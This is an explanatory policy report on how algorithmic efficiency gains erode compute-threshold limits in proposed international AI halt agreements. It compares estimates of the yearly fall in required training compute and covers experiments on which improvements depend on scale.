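# Algorithmic Progress and the Verification of Restrictions on AI Research

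## Why fixed compute limits weaken as algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the amount of computing needed to build a system of a given ability. As researchers find better ways to design and train AI systems and assemble better data, a result that once took a large data centre later takes a small one. This is usually good news, but it is a problem for governments that want to limit how capable AI systems get, because the limits they have written so far are set in terms of computing.

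The problem is most severe for a halt, an agreement under which AI capabilities stop advancing altogether. Some researchers have concluded that a halt could not last if it restricted only computing power, and that governments would have to restrict research as well. Restricting research raises a question of verification, a term that Scher and Thiergart (2024) use in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for any means by which one country can become more confident that another is keeping to an agreement. Inspectors can count chips, but it is much less clear whether they could detect a banned idea or the small experiments behind it.

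### Training, FLOP and compute thresholds

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does well on its training data, and inference runs the finished model to answer questions or do work. Both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. Each arithmetic operation is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would then be the speed of the chips, in operations per second. Developers of large models use specialised AI chips, and Nvidia's H100 is a common standard for comparing them. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is any group of connected chips with the computing speed of 16 H100s.

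A compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger set at a given amount of training compute. The EU and California both use thresholds in laws that don't prohibit any training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's law on frontier models applies from 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

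Proposals for a halt use the same kind of limit to prohibit training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. That is less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model that was near the frontier at the time. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in monitored facilities.

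### Why regulators count compute

A regulator would rather draw the line at a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon or to carry out AI research unaided. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, this rules out a capability limit for a halt, because the dangerous model already exists by the time anyone can test it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the file of weights (the parameters) for a top open model at around one terabyte and calls verifiable deletion of the weights an unsolved problem. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can also run on only a few, so an inspector who arrives after training has far more places to search.

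Training compute is practical to regulate because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, developers cannot train without it, they can estimate the amount before they begin, and regulators can check it afterwards. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

Training compute is also a rough guide to performance. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that these laws are of little help in setting a limit. It is notoriously hard to connect the error score to abilities that matter in the world, and the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, both of which change from year to year. A figure of 10^24 FLOP measures effort precisely, but the capability it corresponds to changes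 over time.

For ordinary regulation, this weakening is mostly a nuisance. Pistillo and colleagues treat a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and want a mechanism for updating it. If the update comes late, some models go unreported, but the leading companies stay above the threshold because they keep using more compute. A halt can't tolerate such gaps, because a single dangerous model trained below the threshold could defeat its purpose.

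### The argument in five steps

The case for restricting research, as Scher and colleagues and Barnett make it, comes down to this:

1. What an AI system can do depends on its training compute, on the algorithms and on the data.
2. A limit on compute leaves developers free to improve the algorithms and the data.
3. While research goes on, they do improve them, and the compute it takes to reach any given capability, a dangerous one included, keeps falling.
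4. Inspectors can reliably watch only computing above a certain scale.
5. Sooner or later, then, the compute for a dangerous capability drops below that scale, and a limit on compute no longer stops anyone from reaching it.

A lasting halt would then have to limit algorithmic progress as well as chips. Scher and colleagues present this as a description of what a halt would require, and concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They and Barnett all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours a halt, so their agreement should count for little.

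The claim that fixed thresholds weaken over time has support well outside that group, however. Article 51 provides for the European Commission to amend the EU threshold in the light of "algorithmic improvements", and according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on building a pause button for AI, innovation would soon leave any fixed threshold outdated. People disagree about the remedy. European lawmakers chose to allow revisions to the number, and the white paper also recommends revising it.

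Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute limit through two effects, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget yields more performance. During a halt, the access effect would bring a forbidden capability within reach of a small hidden cluster, while the performance effect would improve what a law-abiding developer gets from a run just under the threshold. Lowering the threshold would restrict the law-abiding developer but not the hidden cluster, because inspectors don't know it exists.

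### A worked example

Let C0 be the training compute that some capability takes in a reference year, and let g be the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After t years the capability takes

C(t) = C0 / g^t

With g = 3, something that took 10^24 FLOP takes a third of that after one year and a ninth after two. The requirement falls by a factor of M after ln M / ln g years.

The value of g is disputed. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 a year, and the choice of estimate greatly affects how long a threshold remains effective. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

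| Yearly gain, g | Years until the requirement falls a hundredfold | Requirement after one year | Time on 16 H100s after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 73 days |
| 16 | 1.7 | 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 46 days |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 12 days |

The last column is based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions that the chips use FP8, a low-precision number format that makes them faster, and run at half their peak speed. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, unmonitored largely because a prohibited run on one would take impractically long. If the compute requirement fell a hundredfold, a run that now takes two years would take 7.3 days.

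Even at the outset, the delay is less than two years. A covert project with 16 H100s would finish sooner by waiting for improved methods than by starting at once. With g = 3, it could wait about eight and a half months, train for eleven, and finish in under 20 months; with g = 10, the best plan takes about 13 months, including the wait. These figures assume that the project can read or steal whatever the rest of the world discovers. The project could also use more than one cluster. Barnett worries about distributed training, in which many separate clusters train the same model over ordinary network links. In the ideal case, ten hidden clusters could cut the training time tenfold. Efficient methods for doing this also come from research.

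The formula also applies to developers who obey the rules. Multiplying training compute by g^t gives effective compute, the amount that would have been needed for the same result in the reference year. With g = 3, a lawful 10^24 FLOP run carried out 4.2 years after the reference year has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which California's law now classifies a model as a frontier model.

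All these figures depend on C0, and nobody knows C0 for the capabilities a halt is meant to prevent. If it is 10^26 FLOP today, 16 H100s could train such a model in a week after 8.4 years at g = 3, or 2.2 years at g = 60. The compute required also cannot fall forever, because any capability must take some minimum amount, however good the methods. Barnett's limiting case is someone training a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU, but whether efficiency can improve that far is unknown. If the minimum is well above the smallest amount of compute inspectors can monitor, the argument for restricting research would fail, at least in its general form.

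### Three dangers of continued research

Scher and colleagues divide the risk into a steady grind, sudden jumps and new approaches.

For gradual algorithmic progress, the draft uses g = 3, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, based on a trend study by Ho and colleagues (2024). To keep the same assurance about what anyone can build, inspectors would have to shrink the largest permitted unmonitored cluster by the same factor each year. A limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one within three. The regime would then have to monitor consumer computers, which, according to the draft, is probably infeasible and would be wrong to attempt.

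The paper's example of a jump is the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. By the estimate it cites, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The historical average already includes the transformer, so adding jumps to the trend would count them twice. But jumps give the parties less warning. If efficiency rose by exactly a factor of three every year, the parties could watch their margin shrink and negotiate in time. A jump could reduce a hundredfold margin to fourteenfold before anyone outside one laboratory had heard of it. The paper's example of a future jump that would put the agreement at risk is a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference.

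New approaches are the most speculative of the three. Some method other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which all current frontier models use) might produce very capable systems with far less computing, and a compute threshold would then not restrict it. Scher and colleagues expect that other approaches would need much less computing, but this is conjecture. They also argue that an agreement banning only machine learning would encourage researchers to look for methods that fall outside the definition, which seems right.

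Barnett places inference scaling on a spectrum between business as usual and a new paradigm. With inference scaling, a trained model becomes more capable by using more compute on each problem, and this extra compute doesn't count towards its training compute. But if reaching a dangerous level of capability takes a lot of inference, the work may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

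### Ways to avoid restricting research

Research restrictions are unattractive, but at least four other measures might keep a compute limit effective: a safety margin, scheduled cuts to the threshold, removal of the chips, and a halt too short for the limit's decay to matter. By the formula, if any of the first three widens the gap between permitted and dangerous compute tenfold, the limit stays effective for an additional 2.1 years at g = 3, one year at g = 10, or about seven months at g = 60.

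The limit of 10^24 FLOP already includes a safety margin, meaning that it is set well below the level that anyone thinks dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it below the compute used to train the frontier models of 2025, which its researchers did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. Setting a margin requires knowing roughly where the danger begins, and the institute says nobody knows this. It calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, is too little to train a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at every cognitive task).

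Algorithmic progress will also use up part of the margin before the agreement takes effect. The institute imagines entry into force after one or two years, which uses up a factor of 3 to 9 at g = 3 and of 10 to 100 at g = 10. Pistillo and colleagues report that techniques developers apply to a model after its main training can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, and suggest a buffer for that reason alone. At g = 3, that increase equals another year and a half to three years of progress. A bigger margin would cover all this, but it would also forbid more AI that is useful and harmless.

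Lowering the threshold on a schedule assumes that regulators can tell how fast it should fall and that governments will accept every cut. A schedule fixed in advance could be far off, because the right cut after two years is ninefold if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and 3,600-fold if they become 60 times as efficient. The parties could instead adjust the threshold as evidence comes in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes recalibrating it against capability benchmarks.

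The record of revising thresholds is short and not encouraging. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the recommendations are not binding. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU threshold still reflected the technology of 2023, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models are about to cross that threshold, so some of the pressure is presumably to raise it. A halt would need to lower its threshold repeatedly, against the wishes of everyone training just below it. Lowering the threshold also helps only as long as monitors can detect the smaller clusters it covers, and Scher and colleagues think that finding clusters may become quite difficult below 100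 chips.

If governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that supply them, Scher and colleagues think a country trying to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft stops short of this so that people can keep using the AI they already have. Decommissioning assumes that governments would give up that benefit and could find nearly all the chips, since the risk depends on how many remain and hardly at all on the share destroyed. Cutting the hidden stock a hundredfold gains 4.2 years at g = 3. Meanwhile, continued research would make the remaining hardware, including ordinary computers, more useful.

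The remaining option is a short halt, which would work only if its purpose could be achieved quickly. Scher and colleagues want time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. They would prepare for a halt of decades, though they concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially. Others hope that AI systems could do much of the alignment research, in which case a short halt might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that the systems able to do this work may themselves be misaligned.

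Barnett thinks some research restrictions would likely be necessary for restraint beyond "a few months". That looks pessimistic for much of the range he cites. Six months of algorithmic progress would shrink the margin by a factor of 1.7 at g = 3 and 7.7 at g = 60, and a margin that was really a hundredfold would last more than a year even at the fastest rate. His estimate holds if the margin is small to begin with or algorithms improve suddenly. A halt of about a year could probably work without restricting research, though developers would return to their data centres afterwards with a year of better methods.

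### Which premises are empirical

That a limit on compute leaves algorithms and data free is a matter of logic. Most of the rest is open to evidence.

One such question is whether research would continue at the same pace once governments limited compute, since researchers use chips to test their ideas. In the sample of *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), 9 of 36 innovations took negligible FLOP to develop, which suggests that a compute limit would not stop research altogether. For the other 27, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a tight limit might slow much of the research. AI systems that do research could instead raise g. It is also uncertain whether gains measured on very large models carry over to small ones. If some improvements help only at large scale, a project with 16 chips gains less from them than the formula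 implies. No formula can determine the scale below which inspectors can no longer detect computing, because that depends on chips, power supplies and intelligence services.

The answer depends most on g. Researchers can estimate it by tracking either the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed capability or the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute, the two approaches in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A hundredfold margin gives governments a little over four years before they have to decide about research if g is at the low end of the cited range, and about 13 months if it is at the high end.

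## Trend studies: how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The low end of that range, a factor of 3 a year, comes from a single study. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for more than 400 language models, 25 of which they tested themselves. They analysed the 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, that had sufficiently complete records. They measured ability by loss, the measure of text-prediction error used in scaling laws. The texts came from three standard collections, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. Researchers had used these collections for many years, so results existed for both old and new models.

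One common scaling law predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D (words or parts of words) in the training data. Ho and colleagues added the passage of time:

L = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and the other constants come from fitting the equation to the data. The rates a and b are how much more developers get out of each parameter and each token every year, so a recent model performs like an older one that was larger and had more training text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

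The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or gains of 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for policymakers, gives a similar estimate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

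The data stop in 2023, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and omit post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Newer studies measure capability on benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored questions or tasks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so a long trend needs some way of joining them up. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI (a group that tracks AI trends) and Google DeepMind took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models and benchmarks on one scale, much as an exam board compares pupils who sat different papers. They then related a model's capability C to its training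 compute F:

C = k·log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, the estimated gain is about 6 times a year. But this estimate is very sensitive to k, which comes from only twelve models, four in each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. Using Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20 times a year. Across the three generations, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year, and the researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed from the other two.

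Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft agreement, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he selected the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. Its slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

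The slopes vary widely by score level. The compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, and 30,000-fold at 45, where the line is fitted to six models released within seven months. The headline range of 16 to 60 comes from two ways of averaging these slopes. The lower figure is the median. The upper figure is a geometric mean over nine score levels, weighted by Scher's judgement, and is 57 before rounding. Excluding the score of 45 lowers that mean to 25-fold a year, and also excluding the score of 25 lowers it to 17-fold. Because the figure of 60 depends on two of the nine levels, 16 is the better summary of the data.

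Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers many people believed had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The median stayed at 16 and the mean fell to 44, which mostly answers critics who suspected that wasteful models at the start of the lines had made them too steep. A broader objection still holds, because a method that gives a twofold gain at one score level and a 30,000-fold gain at another is not measuring a single stable rate.

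Scher's overall estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. One critic, asked to forecast how far the compute for a score of 65 would fall between September 2025 and September 2026, chose about 13-fold, which is not far from Scher's estimate. They disagreed mainly about how much of such a fall counts as algorithmic progress.

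Two models from one developer illustrate the kind of drop behind these numbers. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher. A tenfold drop in that time is a pace of about 40-fold a year. Even the base versions, before the post-training that teaches a model to reason, were nearly level. This is only one pair, but the comparison doesn't mix models from different companies.

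### The estimates of 2026

The most complete survey is Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, who was also first author on the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and updated data widened the interval for his 2024 estimate to between 1.5 and 64. The survey also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about as much training compute and does far better on a broad knowledge test. That comparison suggests a lower factor of 2 to 5 a year.

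Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found three different rates, depending on what is counted, in a much larger data set: 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and a regression that separates the effects of compute, release date and developer. Gains shared by the whole field came to 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year. The least compute any major developer used to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, or about 6 times a year over the period. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or about 60 times a year. This matches Scher's highest figure, which also comes from tracking the model that used the least compute at each date.

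The latest estimate is also one of the lowest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four earlier results into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. This is not evidence that training progress has slowed, because half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models. Tadepalli weights it this way to estimate how many AI researchers a data centre could run. One of the other results concerns image recognition, and another, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale.

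In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware progress*, Eli Lifland found that required compute falls by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year in most measurements at fixed performance, but his best guess is a factor of 6.3. The table lists each estimate and, from the decay formula, how long required compute would take to fall a hundredfold.

| Source | What it tracks | Gain per year | Range given | Years for a hundredfold fall |
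|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Four pooled results, half the weight on running costs | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on fixed texts, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by the whole field, 2022 to 2025 | 3.5 | None | 3.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 |
| Lifland | Personal best guess | 6.3 | None | 2.5 |
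| Epoch AI | Personal best guess, all training compute | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | Least compute at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | None | 1.7 |
| Scher, overall view | Personal best guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.5 |
| Scher, weighted mean | Least compute at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 57 | None | 1.1 |

These nine figures are not independent. Ho worked on three of them, several rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and the personal guesses draw on the other rows. None of the measured rates includes models released in 2026.

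### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers disagree partly over what to measure. Loss on a fixed text improves with almost any general advance, but it hardly reflects the training that makes a model good at mathematics or at operating a computer. Benchmark scores do reflect that training, which is one reason benchmark studies tend to give higher rates. But scores can also rise without any real progress, because developers know the tests and can choose training data to suit them, and because test questions sometimes leak into that data. A small recent model may then match a large old one on the benchmark but do worse on everything else. Epoch AI lowers its estimate only slightly for this, because it argues that models carry over some of what they learn to new tasks.

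Post-training also improves efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, which the 2024 study does not include. But reasoning models also use far more compute to answer each question. Scher scores them at their highest setting, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is a shift to inference, which a limit on training compute does not cover. Scher cites research in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and concludes that running costs seldom matter. The counterargument is that running costs do matter for the most demanding useful tasks.

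Too few models also have known compute, since leading companies often keep the figure secret, and one missing model can distort a trend. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but there is no good estimate of o1's compute, so Scher's trend line starts from Grok 3 and falls too steeply. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. A trend drawn from those two models alone would have the compute needed falling by a factor of about 240 million a year.

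Mertens and colleagues' results help explain why short trend lines are so erratic. Among models from the major developers, even after adjusting for company and release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. That gap equals more than three years of progress at a factor of 3 a year. A line through the most compute-efficient models therefore partly reflects which developers happened to do well, or specialised in the test.

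Fitting an equation to all the models avoids this problem, but it usually means assuming that every laboratory is equally efficient at a given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction. Ho accepts that growth may be as much as nine times slower than one of his papers estimated.

Finally, many small models learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model, not the larger one it learned from. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes models known to be distilled. Including them changes its estimate only from 6 to 5, though developers often don't say whether they have used distillation. Scher includes distilled models on purpose, because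 anyone trying to catch up will learn from whatever models exist.

### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

That choice makes sense for catch-up progress, which concerns capabilities that an earlier model has reached. Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the best attainable capability that better methods would bring if compute stayed constant. Nobody can observe this directly, because the best models nearly always combine new methods with more compute.

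A developer who is catching up can train on the leading model's outputs, knows that the goal is achievable, and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. None of this help is available for a capability that no model yet has. How long a threshold meant to prevent such a capability will last therefore depends on progress at the frontier, and Scher's 16 to 60 is the wrong figure for estimating it. Scher draws the same distinction and presents his result as a measure of catch-up alone.

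Evidence from frontier models suggests a slower rate. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 would have come without any extra compute. At 0.3 units a year, a developer held to a fixed amount of compute would need nearly two years to go from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Better methods account for a little over half of the yearly improvement, close to the 55% behind Lifland's estimate.

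Mertens and colleagues give methods a much smaller role. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and calculate that scale alone could account for all of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. However, they leave out reasoning models, and the estimates of compute for the largest proprietary models are uncertain. Epoch AI observes that capabilities have since kept rising with little growth in training compute.

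*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gains are uneven. It used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. If dangerous capabilities resemble mathematics more than the other tests, an average over many benchmarks will understate the risk. Still, a rate of 6 or less fits the frontier evidence better than one of 16 or more.

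Catch-up rates matter to a halt in two situations. In the first, a dangerous capability already exists when the halt begins. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, at least a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement. Other developers could match anything those models can do with less compute, and could use them to train new models. In the second, a covert project succeeds and others learn from it.

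In both cases, a halt should weaken one cause of the high estimates. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but, as Epoch AI notes, doesn't make a higher one possible. If nobody trains stronger models, there will be no better teachers, and small models can gain from distillation only until they approach the capability of existing teachers.

### Better data or better algorithms

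The word "algorithmic" may mislead governments about what they would need to restrict. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of the gain comes from better training data. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2, yet performs far better. Millidge attributes this to a shift from barely filtered web pages to material written or generated for the tasks developers care about, such as worked mathematics problems and code. Developers also buy human-made training data from companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge admits that his argument is based on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data.

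*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, later did this on a small scale. It paired each of seven open model recipes with each of seven public data sets, with one recipe and one data set for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

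The combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold that would result if the two gains multiplied. The two gains evidently overlap when measured in compute, so the share attributed to each depends partly on which one comes first.

There are good reasons not to apply this result to frontier models. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 10^24 FLOP. The researchers point out that small models have little capacity to spare for poor data, so they benefit most from careful filtering, while large models can absorb almost any data. They also think model research contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, which small experiments cannot detect.

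The 2024 study also poses a problem for Millidge's case. It measured loss on fixed texts, which training data chosen to raise benchmark scores should hardly improve, and still found that efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of that gain to a few changes in model design and training whose benefit grows with scale. Ho concludes that data and scale both matter, but that neither fully explains the numbers.

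Steven Byrnes, a sceptic about rapid algorithmic progress, also attributes much of the progress to data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He splits that 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for software that makes fuller use of the chips. Only the gains from data and learning algorithms reduce the FLOP required, by a combined 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. The split is guesswork, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, but the result is close to that of the small experiment.

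If Millidge is even partly right, a ban that covered only model designs and training methods would fail to stop much of the progress it was meant to stop. In the small experiment, data alone improved efficiency by a factor of 1.51 a year, compared with 1.57 for data and recipes together. At those rates, a hundredfold margin would have lasted about eleven years under such a ban and ten years without it.

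An effective ban would also have to cover filtering, machine-generated training text, demonstrations by paid experts, and the simulated software in which models practise tasks. Much of this looks like ordinary office work, but some of it would be hard to hide at its present scale, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Filtering is cheaper and easier to hide, but its gains are limited because most of the data sets in the experiment are selections from the same web crawl.

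### Which conclusions depend on the rate

At every central estimate in the table, continued research would use up a hundredfold margin within about five years. At any of these rates, a fixed limit would not be enough for a halt meant to last decades. Even if the compute required fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year, as in the small experiment, it would fall about 8,000-fold in twenty years, unless it reached some minimum first.

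The case for restricting research from the first day depends on the high estimates. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 or more a year, a hundredfold margin lasts less than twenty months and could be gone before an agreement takes effect. If it falls by a factor of 2.5 to 6 a year, governments would have two and a half to five years, so they could put the compute limit into force, watch the trend and negotiate over research afterwards. Because the high estimates measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, they are a reason for haste mainly where a dangerous capability already exists.

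However, a government that wants assurance cannot plan around the central estimates alone, because the upper bounds for the Rosetta Stone estimate, Ho's best guess and the updated 2024 study are all 50 times a year or more. At 50 times a year, a hundredfold margin lasts about fourteen months.

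## Controlled experiments: which improvements depend on large scale

Trend studies compare finished models that differ in dozens of ways, so they can't isolate the change that made a model more efficient, or show whether it would help a project with only a few chips. Most assume it would. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, assumes in its main estimate that better methods add the same amount of capability at every level of training compute. This assumption matters for a halt because a method that works well in a large data centre may do little for a hidden cluster. The largest training runs now use about ten thousand times as much compute as 16 H100s can deliver in a week.

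In a controlled experiment, researchers train one model with a new method and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is the method's compute-equivalent gain:

G = C_old / C_new

A gain of 2 means the new method halves the compute needed, and a gain below 1 means it needs more compute than the old method. Researchers then repeat the comparison with larger models. If the gain stays the same, a small project benefits as much as a large one. If the gain changes with training compute, the method is a scale-dependent improvement.

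Scaling laws show how the gain can change. Loss never reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable, but the part above that floor falls in proportion to C^(−α) as training compute C grows. If the old and new methods have different exponents, the gain is

G(C) = K · C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where C is the compute that the new method uses and K is a constant. With equal exponents, G is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, G keeps growing as compute grows.

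### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

The yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated compounds to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain experimentally. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one part of a modern system with an older counterpart and measured how much efficiency the system lost.

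The test model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The largest gain, 1.87, came from normalising (keeping the numbers inside the network in a steady range) before each layer's calculations instead of after them. The AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, gave a gain of 1.67 over a simpler optimiser. Rotary encoding, which marks each word's position, gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

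These gains did not multiply, although trend studies usually assume that such gains do. The separate results and the gain from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer multiply to 21.7, but a complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that swapping a single part exaggerates its importance, much as a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the Model T did. They then included published estimates for better data, better tokenisers (which cut text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token). This brought the total to only about 76, leaving a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

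Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared how long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and transformers scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once. The team trained both on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The exponent relating loss to compute was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain from a decade of progress is perhaps 20-fold. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a frontier training budget in 2023, the gain is about 3,360-fold.

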